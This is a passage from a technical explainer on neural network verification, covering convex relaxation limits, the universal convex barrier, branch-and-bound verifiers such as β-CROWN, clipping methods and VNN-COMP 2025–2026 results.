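1. Zoom in on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The network has finitely many neurons, so they divide the plane into finitely many regions on which the network is linear. Somewhere on the diagonal there is a small square in which every neuron is always active, always inactive, or switches exactly on the diagonal. In a small enough square, the relaxation's own intervals also identify the stable neurons.
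2. Shift and rescale the square so that it is centred at zero and contains the unit square. Adding a constant to both inputs adds it to their maximum as well, and multiplying both by a positive number multiplies the maximum, so the adjusted network still computes the maximum.
3. Merge the neurons. With z = x₁ − x₂, every unstable neuron bends only at z = 0, so any weighted sum of them has the form γz + αReLU(z). A ReLU applied to such a sum has this form again. For example, ReLU(−2z + ReLU(z)) equals −2z + 2ReLU(z). Merging layer by layer leaves a linear function of the inputs plus a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂).
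4. Compare the result with the maximum. The only network of this form that computes it is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose upper bound on the unit square is 1.5 instead of 1.

Step 3 never loosens the relaxation, because a function of z with a single bend is either convex or concave, and the triangle relaxation of one ReLU describes its convex hull exactly. The original network's bounds are therefore no tighter than the merged network's, which contradicts the assumption that the original bounds were exact.

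The chord is exact at both ends of the interval when there is one input, but with two inputs the triangle's upper edge is too high at two corners of the box, including one where the maximum is largest.

The theorem about the maximum rules out exactness but not close approximation. An earlier theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev shows that, for any continuous function and any tolerance, some finite network has interval bounds that match the function's true range on every box to within that tolerance. For example, some network stays within 0.001 of max(x₁, x₂) and has almost exact interval bounds. Finding such networks is a separate problem, but the theorem about the maximum cannot by itself explain why networks with certified training classify so much worse than ordinary ones.

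### Relaxing a whole layer at once

A simple network with one hidden layer computes the maximum, and a relaxation that treats that layer jointly bounds it exactly. In the first version of their paper, *Multi-Neuron Unleashes Expressivity of ReLU Networks Under Convex Relaxation* (2024), Mao, Zhang and Vechev claimed that relaxing each layer jointly gives exact bounds for every ReLU network. The current version, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2026), proves that this is false. Mao and colleagues have formalised its results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

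Their results concern the tightest layerwise relaxation. At each layer, it takes every point allowed as input, pairs it with the layer's exact output, and keeps the convex hull of these pairs. The outputs in this hull become the allowed inputs to the next layer. Weighted sums and activations count as separate layers. No relaxation whose constraints each involve only two neighbouring layers can be tighter. Mao and colleagues classify k-ReLU and PRIMA as looser versions of this relaxation, and describe the tightest version as already requiring a lot of computation for large networks.

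This relaxation has no gap for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, because the output is a weighted sum of the layer's values and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. For the running example h, the bound is therefore 0.25, the true minimum.

A second hidden layer is enough to break this. The counterexample that Mao and colleagues give has a true minimum of 1, but every layerwise relaxation returns at most 0. The point (1, 1) causes the failure because it lies in the convex hull of the values that the first hidden layer can produce, but no input produces it. We can reproduce the effect with a single input x between −2 and 2. The first hidden layer computes

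z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(−x)

and the rest of the network computes

|z₁ − 1| + |z₂ − 1|

where each absolute value takes two more ReLUs. For every input, at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 0, so at least one of the two terms is 1. The true minimum is therefore 1, at x = 1 and x = −1.

The pairs (z₁, z₂) that inputs can produce form an L, with one arm from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The convex hull of the L is a filled triangle, and (1, 1) is the midpoint of its long side, halfway between the values for x = 2 and x = −2. The relaxation must therefore include (1, 1) among the possible inputs to the next layer. Both absolute values are 0 at this point, so the lower bound cannot exceed 0.

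Treating the later layers more carefully doesn't help, since the network's exact output at (1, 1) is already 0. Constraints from those layers cannot exclude the point either, because the relaxation derives them to hold for every point it allows into the layer, including (1, 1). Mao and colleagues prove more generally that, for any network split into a first part followed by a second, no layerwise relaxation can give a better lower bound than the minimum of the second part over the convex hull of the first part's outputs.

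Multiplying the output weights by T raises the true minimum to T while the relaxed bound stays at or below 0. The error can therefore be arbitrarily large, and Mao and colleagues prove this for any convex input set bounded by flat faces, as long as it contains more than one point. Scaling the weights is a cheap way to enlarge an error, because it enlarges all the network's outputs too. But the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true range of the output. For example, we can keep the first hidden layer and replace the rest of the network with

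C · min(z₁, z₂)

which two more ReLU layers can compute. This output is 0 for every input, but at (1, 1) it is C, so a layerwise relaxation has to allow values up to at least C for a network that always outputs 0.

### Relaxing most of the layers at once

A verifier could instead relax several consecutive layers jointly. If the hull covers every layer, the bound is exact, but computing it is as hard as the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues considered relaxations that cover a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, using every window of that length. They proved that for any fraction below 1, there are still networks with arbitrarily large error.

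The proof inserts layers between the two parts of the network above. These layers pass z₁ and z₂ on unchanged, which is easy to arrange because a ReLU leaves non-negative numbers as they are. The padded network computes the same function, but with enough padding, no window reaches from the first part to the second. A window that contains the first part can describe exactly how z₁ and z₂ depend on x, but it can pass on only the set of values it allows for (z₁, z₂), and that set still includes (1, 1).

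How much padding is needed depends on the fraction of layers the relaxation covers at a time. The example has five layers, counting weighted sums and activations separately. With 55 layers of padding, the network has 60 layers, so a relaxation that covers 90% of them at a time has a window of 54 layers, which cannot span the padding. If the relaxation covers 99% of the layers, 595 layers of padding are enough.

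This construction works for any fixed fraction, but it relies on an artificial network. A verifier that first deleted the identity layers would recover the five-layer network, which joint relaxation of five layers bounds exactly. The theorem therefore shows that each relaxation in this family fails on some network, but it doesn't provide a single network on which every relaxation fails.

Mao and colleagues extended the results beyond ReLUs. The layerwise theorem holds for any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, since networks with such functions can approximate the constructions above as closely as necessary. The version with windows covers tanh and the sigmoid, among others. A tanh layer cannot copy its input exactly, so each padding layer instead sends −1, 0 and 1 to about −0.76, 0 and 0.76, and the next weighted sum scales these values back to −1, 0 and 1. The impossible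 point starts halfway between two possible points and stays halfway between them through any number of layers.

Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier and say it applies to every fixed convex relaxation with finite resources. Their theorems, however, cover only relaxations in which each constraint spans fewer layers than the whole network. The cuts in GCP-CROWN and the products in the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues can link the first layer to the last, so these relaxations can fall outside the theorems.

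For those methods, a similar conclusion follows because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A polynomial-time relaxation that was exact on every network would solve all NP-complete problems in polynomial time, which almost all computer scientists consider impossible. The theorems of Mao and colleagues do not need this assumption, and they cover even exponential-time relaxations, but only those in a particular class.

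### Exact bounds through rewriting

Mao and colleagues also show that, for every continuous piecewise linear function and every input set of the kind described above, some ReLU network computes the function on that set and has exact bounds under the tightest layerwise relaxation.

To prove this, Mao and colleagues start from a network that computes the function and widen its hidden layers with neurons that copy the inputs. They argue that the last hidden layer then carries enough information about the inputs for the relaxation to find the convex hull of the whole function. But the example with the point (1, 1) shows that copying alone is not enough. The first hidden layer in that example already contains the input, since z₁ − z₂ always equals x, and the relaxation still allows (1, 1) together with x = 0. Carrying x through the later layers would not exclude that combination.

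The result still holds, because clipping the output gives exact bounds. Let f be any network that computes the function, and let m and M be its exact minimum and maximum on the input set. Two nested ReLUs, as in the ramps of Baader and colleagues, produce the clipped network

g(x) = M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f(x) − m))

For every allowed input, f(x) lies between m and M, so both ReLUs are active and g(x) equals f(x). The relaxation may allow values of f far outside this range, but the inner ReLU cuts off everything below m and the outer one everything above M, so the proven bounds are exactly m and M.

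This doesn't yield a verification algorithm, because building g requires knowing m and M, and finding m is the verification problem. If a verifier used a guess for m that was too high, g would no longer compute f, so bounds that are valid for g could be wrong for f.

Clipping works equally well with much weaker relaxations. Interval propagation also gives exact bounds for g, because the argument only requires the relaxation to keep the output of a ReLU non-negative. This is consistent with the theorem of Baader and colleagues, who require one network to have exact bounds on every box, while Mao and colleagues fix the input set in advance and may choose a new network for each set.

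The maximum of two inputs shows the difference. On the unit square, the clipped network is

1 − ReLU(1 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

and the full relaxation bounds it exactly between 0 and 1. If both inputs range only from 0 to 0.5, the true maximum is 0.5, but the outer ReLU is now always active and clips nothing. The full relaxation's upper bound is then 0.75.

Joint relaxations still have an advantage under the stricter standard. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the maximum of two inputs with one hidden layer, so the tightest layerwise relaxation bounds it exactly on every box. No single-neuron relaxation can do this for any network that computes the maximum. A much weaker joint relaxation is enough here, as long as it relates the neuron's output to the neighbouring value x₂. k-ReLU is no tighter than the triangle on this network because there is only one unstable neuron to group. Mao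 and colleagues extend the example to any number of inputs by taking the maximum of the first two, then of the result and the third, and so on. Each intermediate result is independent of the inputs not yet used, so impossible combinations of values don't build up.

Mao and colleagues take the positive result as a sign that certified training with multi-neuron relaxations may be more effective, but they leave this for future work. Exactness by clipping is weak evidence for this, because interval propagation can achieve it too. The result for the maximum is better evidence, but it covers only one function, and training would still have to find the right weights.

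### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems show that bad networks exist, and the proofs construct them by hand, but neither estimates the gap on a network trained for a task. On the MNIST networks that Salman and colleagues tested, the full relaxation left a much larger gap after adversarial training than after training against the relaxation. The universal barrier applies equally in both cases, so it cannot account for the difference.

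The worst-case theorem is also a poor guide to how much computing time to spend on a relaxation. It does not support the conclusion on Mao and colleagues' conference poster that the barrier discourages giving up efficiency for more precision than current methods provide. Affine-image SDP-CROWN takes longer per image than α-CROWN, but it verified many more images than earlier methods on networks without Lipschitz training. One could construct a network on which this method also fails, but that would not change its results on trained classifiers.

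The 2019 convex relaxation barrier of Salman and colleagues is an equality that gives the best single-neuron bound for each network and input set, such as −0.25 for h. The universal barrier does not give a bound for a particular network, but it also limits multi-neuron relaxations, which can give tighter bounds than the 2019 barrier allows, as the tightest layerwise relaxation does on h.

The universal barrier rules out a complete verifier that consists only of a relaxation from the class it covers. Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier should use convex relaxations as one step of a larger procedure, such as branch and bound, which applies them to smaller and smaller parts of the problem.

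## Splitting the problem into cases

The triangle relaxation of h lets the last neuron output 0.5 for an input of 0, because it averages a state in which the neuron is active with one in which it is inactive. A verifier can rule out such averages by treating the two states as separate cases. Branch and bound does this systematically:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole input box. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
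2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron with input y and output z. In one case y ≥ 0, so z = y. In the other y ≤ 0, so z = 0.
3. Bound the margin in each case, and close every case whose bound is positive.
4. Split each remaining case at another unstable neuron, and go back to step 3.

Every allowed input belongs to at least one case, so the lowest of the bounds holds for the whole box. The proof is complete once the verifier has proved the property in every case, and the verifier can stop early if it finds a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the lowest bound so far is still valid.

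### One split of the running example

Over the whole box, the best slopes prove only h ≥ −0.25. We now split the last neuron, whose input is x₁. If x₁ ≥ 0, this neuron outputs x₁, and

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2x₁ + 0.25

Lower lines with slope 1 for the two remaining ReLUs add up to 2x₁, so h ≥ 0.25. If x₁ ≤ 0, the last neuron outputs 0, and

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + 0.25

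Here lower lines with slope 0.5 add up to x₁, and again h ≥ 0.25.

Both halves give the true minimum, so a single split certifies a bound that no choice of slopes could certify without it. The split removes the last neuron's upper line, which caused the whole gap. It also lets the verifier use different slopes in the two halves. The first half needs a slope of 1 to give 0.25, while the second needs a common slope of at most 0.5.

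Splitting also overcomes the universal barrier. No layerwise relaxation could prove the true minimum of the network |z₁ − 1| + |z₂ − 1|, because the impossible point (1, 1) lies halfway between the values of (z₁, z₂) at x = 2 and x = −2. Splitting at x = 0 puts these two inputs in different cases, and averaging points within either case cannot produce (1, 1). The triangle relaxation is then enough to prove the true minimum of 1.

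### Why full splitting is exact, and how many cases it can take

Once a verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case. The inputs in each case form a box with parts cut off by flat boundaries, so a linear program finds the exact minimum of the margin there. The smallest of these minima is the true minimum over the whole box.

With n unstable neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. Many of them usually close long before the verifier has split every neuron, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose a network adds up n copies of h, each with its own two inputs. The true minimum is 0.25n. Before any split, each copy contributes −0.25 to the relaxed bound, and splitting its last neuron raises this to 0.25. Further splits cannot raise it more, because every case contains the point x₁ = x₂ = 0, where h really is 0.25. After splits in k of the copies, the bound is

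0.25k − 0.25(n − k)

which is positive only if k is more than half of n. Every case therefore needs more than n/2 splits. Ten copies require 64 cases. A hundred copies require 2⁵¹, more than two quadrillion, although the network has only 400 hidden neurons and its minimum is 25.

A verifier could avoid this by detecting that the copies share no inputs and bounding each one separately, but trained networks rarely consist of parts that share no inputs.

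### Carrying a split through bound propagation

Splitting h was convenient because its input was x₁ itself, so each half was a smaller box. A condition on most other neurons cuts the box at an angle, and bound propagation needs a multiplier to account for that condition.

*Beta-CROWN* adds this multiplier during the backward pass. Suppose the pass has reached a split neuron j whose output has coefficient aⱼ. The coefficient of its input yⱼ then becomes

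aⱼ − βⱼ in the case yⱼ ≥ 0

βⱼ in the case yⱼ ≤ 0

where βⱼ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. The extra term, −βⱼyⱼ or βⱼyⱼ, is never positive for inputs that belong to the case, so the bound stays valid. With βⱼ = 0, the method reduces to CROWN.

Take the half of h where x₁ ≤ 0, and suppose the verifier uses DeepPoly's slope of 0 for the first two neurons. Adding βx₁ gives

h ≥ (β − 1)x₁ + 0.25

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole box is 0.25 − |β − 1|. The bound is −0.75 without the multiplier (β = 0) and 0.25 with β = 1.

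A verifier can use gradient ascent to find good multipliers together with the slopes that α-CROWN tunes. For fixed slopes, the bound is concave in the multipliers. *Beta-CROWN* proves that, with fixed pre-activation intervals, the bound from the best slopes and multipliers equals the value of the linear program for that case, including its split conditions. This extends the equality between the best slopes and the full relaxation to problems with splits.

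The multipliers also reveal empty cases. Suppose one split requires x ≥ 0.5 and another requires x ≤ −0.5. With the same multiplier β for both,

f ≥ f − β(x − 0.5) + β(x + 0.5) = f + β

so the bound grows without limit as β increases, and the verifier can discard the case. Ordinary bound propagation cannot detect this. Branch and bound with CROWN alone is therefore incomplete, and needs a linear-programming solver to check the cases that remain after full splitting. With the multipliers it is complete.

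### Many loose bounds or a few tight ones

A complete verifier's running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. If the verifier settles every case one split earlier, the number of cases falls by half. To avoid increasing the total time, a bound that takes twice as long to compute therefore has to save at least one level of splitting, and one that takes 1,000 times as long has to save about ten.

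*Beta-CROWN* compared several complete verifiers on 100 robustness questions about a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per question. The averages for four of them were:

| Bound used in each case | Rule for choosing neurons | Cases | Time (s) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program with triangles | BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| Tighter relaxation than triangles, on a GPU | BaBSR | 12,005 | 382 | 7% |
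| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |

The linear-programming verifier bounded one case every 2.3 seconds. β-CROWN with the same rule bounded about 2,250 cases per second, because a GPU can process a large batch of cases at once. To make up for this difference, linear programming would need about 12 fewer levels of splitting. It cannot achieve this by being tighter, since β-CROWN can reach the same value with the same intervals. The verifier in the second row stayed fairly close to β-CROWN with about one fortieth of the cases, because its relaxation is tighter. Its times come from an earlier publication, so some of the difference may be due to hardware.

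A relaxation can also prove much more with splits than without them. On the small convolutional MNIST network where the full relaxation verified 242 of 1,000 images and OptC2V verified 436, β-CROWN with splits verified 727. At most 732 images could be robust, because the network misclassified the others or an attack succeeded on them. β-CROWN took 7 seconds per image on average, compared with 55 for OptC2V. PRIMA, which uses joint constraints but no splits, verified 598 images and took 42 seconds per image.

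### Which neuron to split, and which case to visit next

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron can fail to improve the bound. If we split the first neuron of h instead of the last, the impossible point with x₁ = x₂ = 0 satisfies the conditions of both cases, and the bound stays at −0.25 in each. Splitting the second neuron as well produces four cases, and the bound is still −0.25 in the two where the neurons have different states.

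BaBSR, the rule in most rows of the table, uses one backward pass to estimate how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB uses these estimates only to shortlist neurons, then runs bound propagation for each candidate split and picks the best. On the network in the table, this cut the number of cases by more than half and nearly halved the time. On a deeper network, it reduced the average number of cases from 205 to 41, but the time fell only from 6.1 to 5.7 seconds, partly because testing the candidates takes time.

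For networks with few inputs, verifiers often split the input box, halving the range of one input at a time. This narrows the intervals of all the neurons at once. It works well for the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, but not for image networks. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs in a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The order in which a verifier visits the cases matters if the network is unsafe, because one counterexample ends the search. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each open case a score that rises with the number of splits behind it and with how negative its bound is. Splitting leaves less room for error in the relaxation, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to indicate a real counterexample. Their method, ABONN, mostly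 follows the highest scores but sometimes tries other branches, as in Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. In tests on 552 problems, its largest speedups over the baselines were 15.2 times on MNIST and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10. If the network is robust, the order matters much less, since the verifier has to close every case.

### Fewer cases with a joint relaxation

Mao and colleagues compare relaxations by partition complexity, the number of convex pieces a verifier must split the input set into before its bounds become exact. Under the stopping rules they set for each method, the tightest layerwise relaxation never needs more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation. This is expected because a tighter relaxation settles every case that a looser one does.

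The difference can be very large. For the sum of 100 copies of h, the tightest layerwise relaxation is exact without any split, while the triangle relaxation needs 2⁵¹ cases. Checking them at 2,000 cases per second would take more than 30,000 years.

Partition complexity does not include the time per case, however. The sum of 100 copies has 300 unstable neurons in one layer, and computing the joint convex hull of a general layer of that size can take exponential time. Using the hull can therefore reduce the number of cases but make each one much slower. A compromise is to add a few joint constraints that are quick to compute and avoid many splits, as GCP-CROWN does with cutting planes. The sum of copies needs just one such constraint per copy, z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2z₄.

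### Narrower intervals inside each case

A split condition also narrows the range of other neurons, but verifiers have made little use of this. β-CROWN can in principle recompute every hidden neuron's interval in every case. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reports that existing implementations compute these intervals only once, at the start, because there are far more hidden neurons than outputs. On one network with three hidden layers, recomputing them all could take 10 seconds per case.

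Clip-and-Verify turns the split conditions into linear constraints on the inputs and uses them in two ways. Suppose x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, and a hidden neuron receives −2x₁ − x₂. Without the split constraint, the smallest value the neuron can receive is −3.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and by symmetry x₂ is also at most 0. On the smaller box the neuron's lower limit is 0, so the neuron is stable. The verifier can reuse its existing linear bounds to update all the other neurons' intervals on the smaller box. For the network above, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

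Complete clipping works on one neuron at a time and keeps the slanted boundary. For any β ≥ 0,

−2x₁ − x₂ ≥ −2x₁ − x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

and the minimum of the right-hand side on the original box is β − |β − 2| − |β − 1|. This function bends only at β = 1 and β = 2, where a coefficient changes sign, so the verifier just has to check those points. The best value is 1, at β = 2, and it is the exact lower limit. With many inputs, sorting the bends is enough to find the best one. If there are several conditions, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

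When the verifier splits inputs instead of neurons, it can use the linear bound on the margin to limit which inputs it still has to check. For example, with slopes of 0.5, bound propagation proved h ≥ −0.5x₁ − 0.25. This bound is positive wherever x₁ is below −0.5, so the verifier can discard that quarter of the box and continue with the rest.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on three competition benchmarks with input splits. ACAS Xu contains the collision-avoidance networks, lsnc concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for tasks such as database indexing.

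| Benchmark | Clipping | Cases (millions) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | none | 7.2 | 281 |
| ACAS Xu | relaxed | 2.6 | 150 |
| ACAS Xu | complete | 1.5 | 169 |
| lsnc | none | 142.3 | 115 |
| lsnc | relaxed | 66.4 | 98 |
| lsnc | complete | 5.3 | 84 |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 | 1,581 |
| nn4sys | relaxed | 2.3 | 1,166 |
| nn4sys | complete | 2.1 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always gives the fewest cases, but it is the fastest method only on lsnc, where it removes 96% of the cases and saves 27% of the time. On nn4sys it removes half of the cases but takes 80% longer than no clipping. Counting cases alone is therefore a poor way to compare verifiers.

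Complete clipping, the tighter method, is faster on much harder problems. When used to prove that a flying robot's controller is stable, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a larger version of the problem, only complete clipping finished within three days.

Clipping helped less on image classifiers. On 200 verification problems for CIFAR-100 networks, it raised the number proved from 119 to 126 with β-CROWN and from 121 to 131 with BICCOS cuts. At most 168 could be proved, because attacks found counterexamples for the rest.

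### When more time does not help

If the number of cases doubles with every level of splitting, 200 times as much time buys fewer than eight more levels. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, show how little this can be worth. These are some of the shares of images that α,β-CROWN verified with different time limits, in per cent:

| Network | ReLUs | 10 s | 30 s | 2,000 s | Upper limit from attacks |
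|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 33 | 35 | 40 | 90 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 800 | 23 | 28 | 28 | 86 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 41 | 43 | 44 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 34 | 40 | 42 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 107,496 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The last network, a residual network, was trained against Wong and Kolter's relaxation, and the verifier decides every image in about two seconds. The first network has less than 1/200 as many neurons, but the verifier leaves half of its images undecided after 2,000 seconds. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and training matters more. However, the residual network classifies only 29% of images correctly, so its easy proofs are of little use.

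Loose intervals for hidden neurons seem to be a large part of the problem. On an MNIST network with the same layout as the one in the first row, *Beta-CROWN* verified 69.9% of images after spending most of the time limit computing some of these intervals by integer programming. Computing them this way for all neurons works only for small networks.

Liao and colleagues use integer programming more sparingly. They require the exact formulation's state variables to be whole numbers only for a few important neurons, and keep the triangle relaxation for the rest. In h, requiring a whole number for the last neuron alone gives an exact answer, as one split did. The solver still splits internally, but the number of combinations depends only on the selected neurons. The method solves many of these small problems to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons and then on the margin.

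To select the neurons, it solves one linear program with triangle relaxations and measures which relaxed neurons affect the solution most. This needs about one sixth as many integer variables as an earlier rule for the same accuracy. The complete procedure runs α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images, then applies partial integer programming to the rest. On the hard networks, the largest of which has about two million parameters, it reduced the share of undecided images from 20–58% to 8–15% and took 46 to 417 seconds per image on average. Computing a slower, more precise bound was a better use of time on such networks than checking millions of additional cases.

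Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, reduce the number of whole-number variables in a different way. They write the ReLU as

ReLU(y) = (y + |y|)/2

If a minimisation contains |y| with a positive weight, a linear program can replace |y| with a variable t, where t ≥ y and t ≥ −y, because minimising makes t as small as possible, which is |y|. With a negative weight, minimising would make t as large as possible, so only neurons with negative weights need a whole-number variable. In h, that is only the last neuron, the one we split. When we maximise h, the signs reverse, so the first two neurons need whole-number variables and the last does not. The two problems together need three whole-number variables instead of six.

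This saving applies only to the last hidden layer. *SART* proves that the variables in earlier layers cannot be reduced further unless P = NP. Its verifier, LayerABS, works around this limit by treating each layer in turn as the last one while it computes intervals. Across benchmarks, LayerABS lowered the timeout rate by up to 40% and the verification time by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN, but typical gains may be smaller.

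### What verifiers can settle in 2026

The annual competition gives the broadest picture of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 questions in total. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its two developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools again combined bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

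One entry, SuperSimple, shows how far a verifier gets without splitting. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It produced 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN, but it ran without a GPU and had no results on some benchmarks. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved on a malware classifier, but 54 of 139 on the collision-avoidance networks.

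These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
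| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN answered every question about it. But some of those questions allow changes to only one pixel, which presumably leaves most neurons stable. The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, but no tool proved any property of them. They round their weights and activations to 1 or −1, so their activation functions have a jump instead of a bend. The competition also included 60 questions about networks with certified training, chosen so that many were hard, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

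The results for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet understate how well verifiers do on these networks, because the benchmark organisers left out images that CROWN can verify on its own. However, both networks were trained using CROWN bounds. Verifiers still mostly fail on large networks with ordinary or adversarial training at the usual radii. In CTBENCH, for example, a verifier with case splits certified none of the images it tried on such networks.

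On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark leaves out images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers or invalid counterexamples on other benchmarks. It may have found a better method, but the competition could not establish this.

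### Large language models

No benchmark in the 2026 competition contains a large language model. The vision transformers use the same attention mechanism, but they have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Even so, at a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN did not resolve 77 of the 200 questions within the limit of 100 seconds each. A language model with a billion parameters is more than 10,000 times as large as these transformers. Difficulty also depends on the operations in the network. Attention multiplies neuron values together, so a verifier has to relax those products as well as the activation functions.

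In safeNLP, the competition's only language benchmark, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier that takes 30 such numbers. The benchmark has two of these classifiers, one of which detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The allowed inputs form the smallest box that contains the numbers for a sentence and for several rewordings of it.

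α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions, but the box is a rough substitute for "every sentence with the same meaning". It can leave out rewordings that nobody generated, so a proof may not cover them. It also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.
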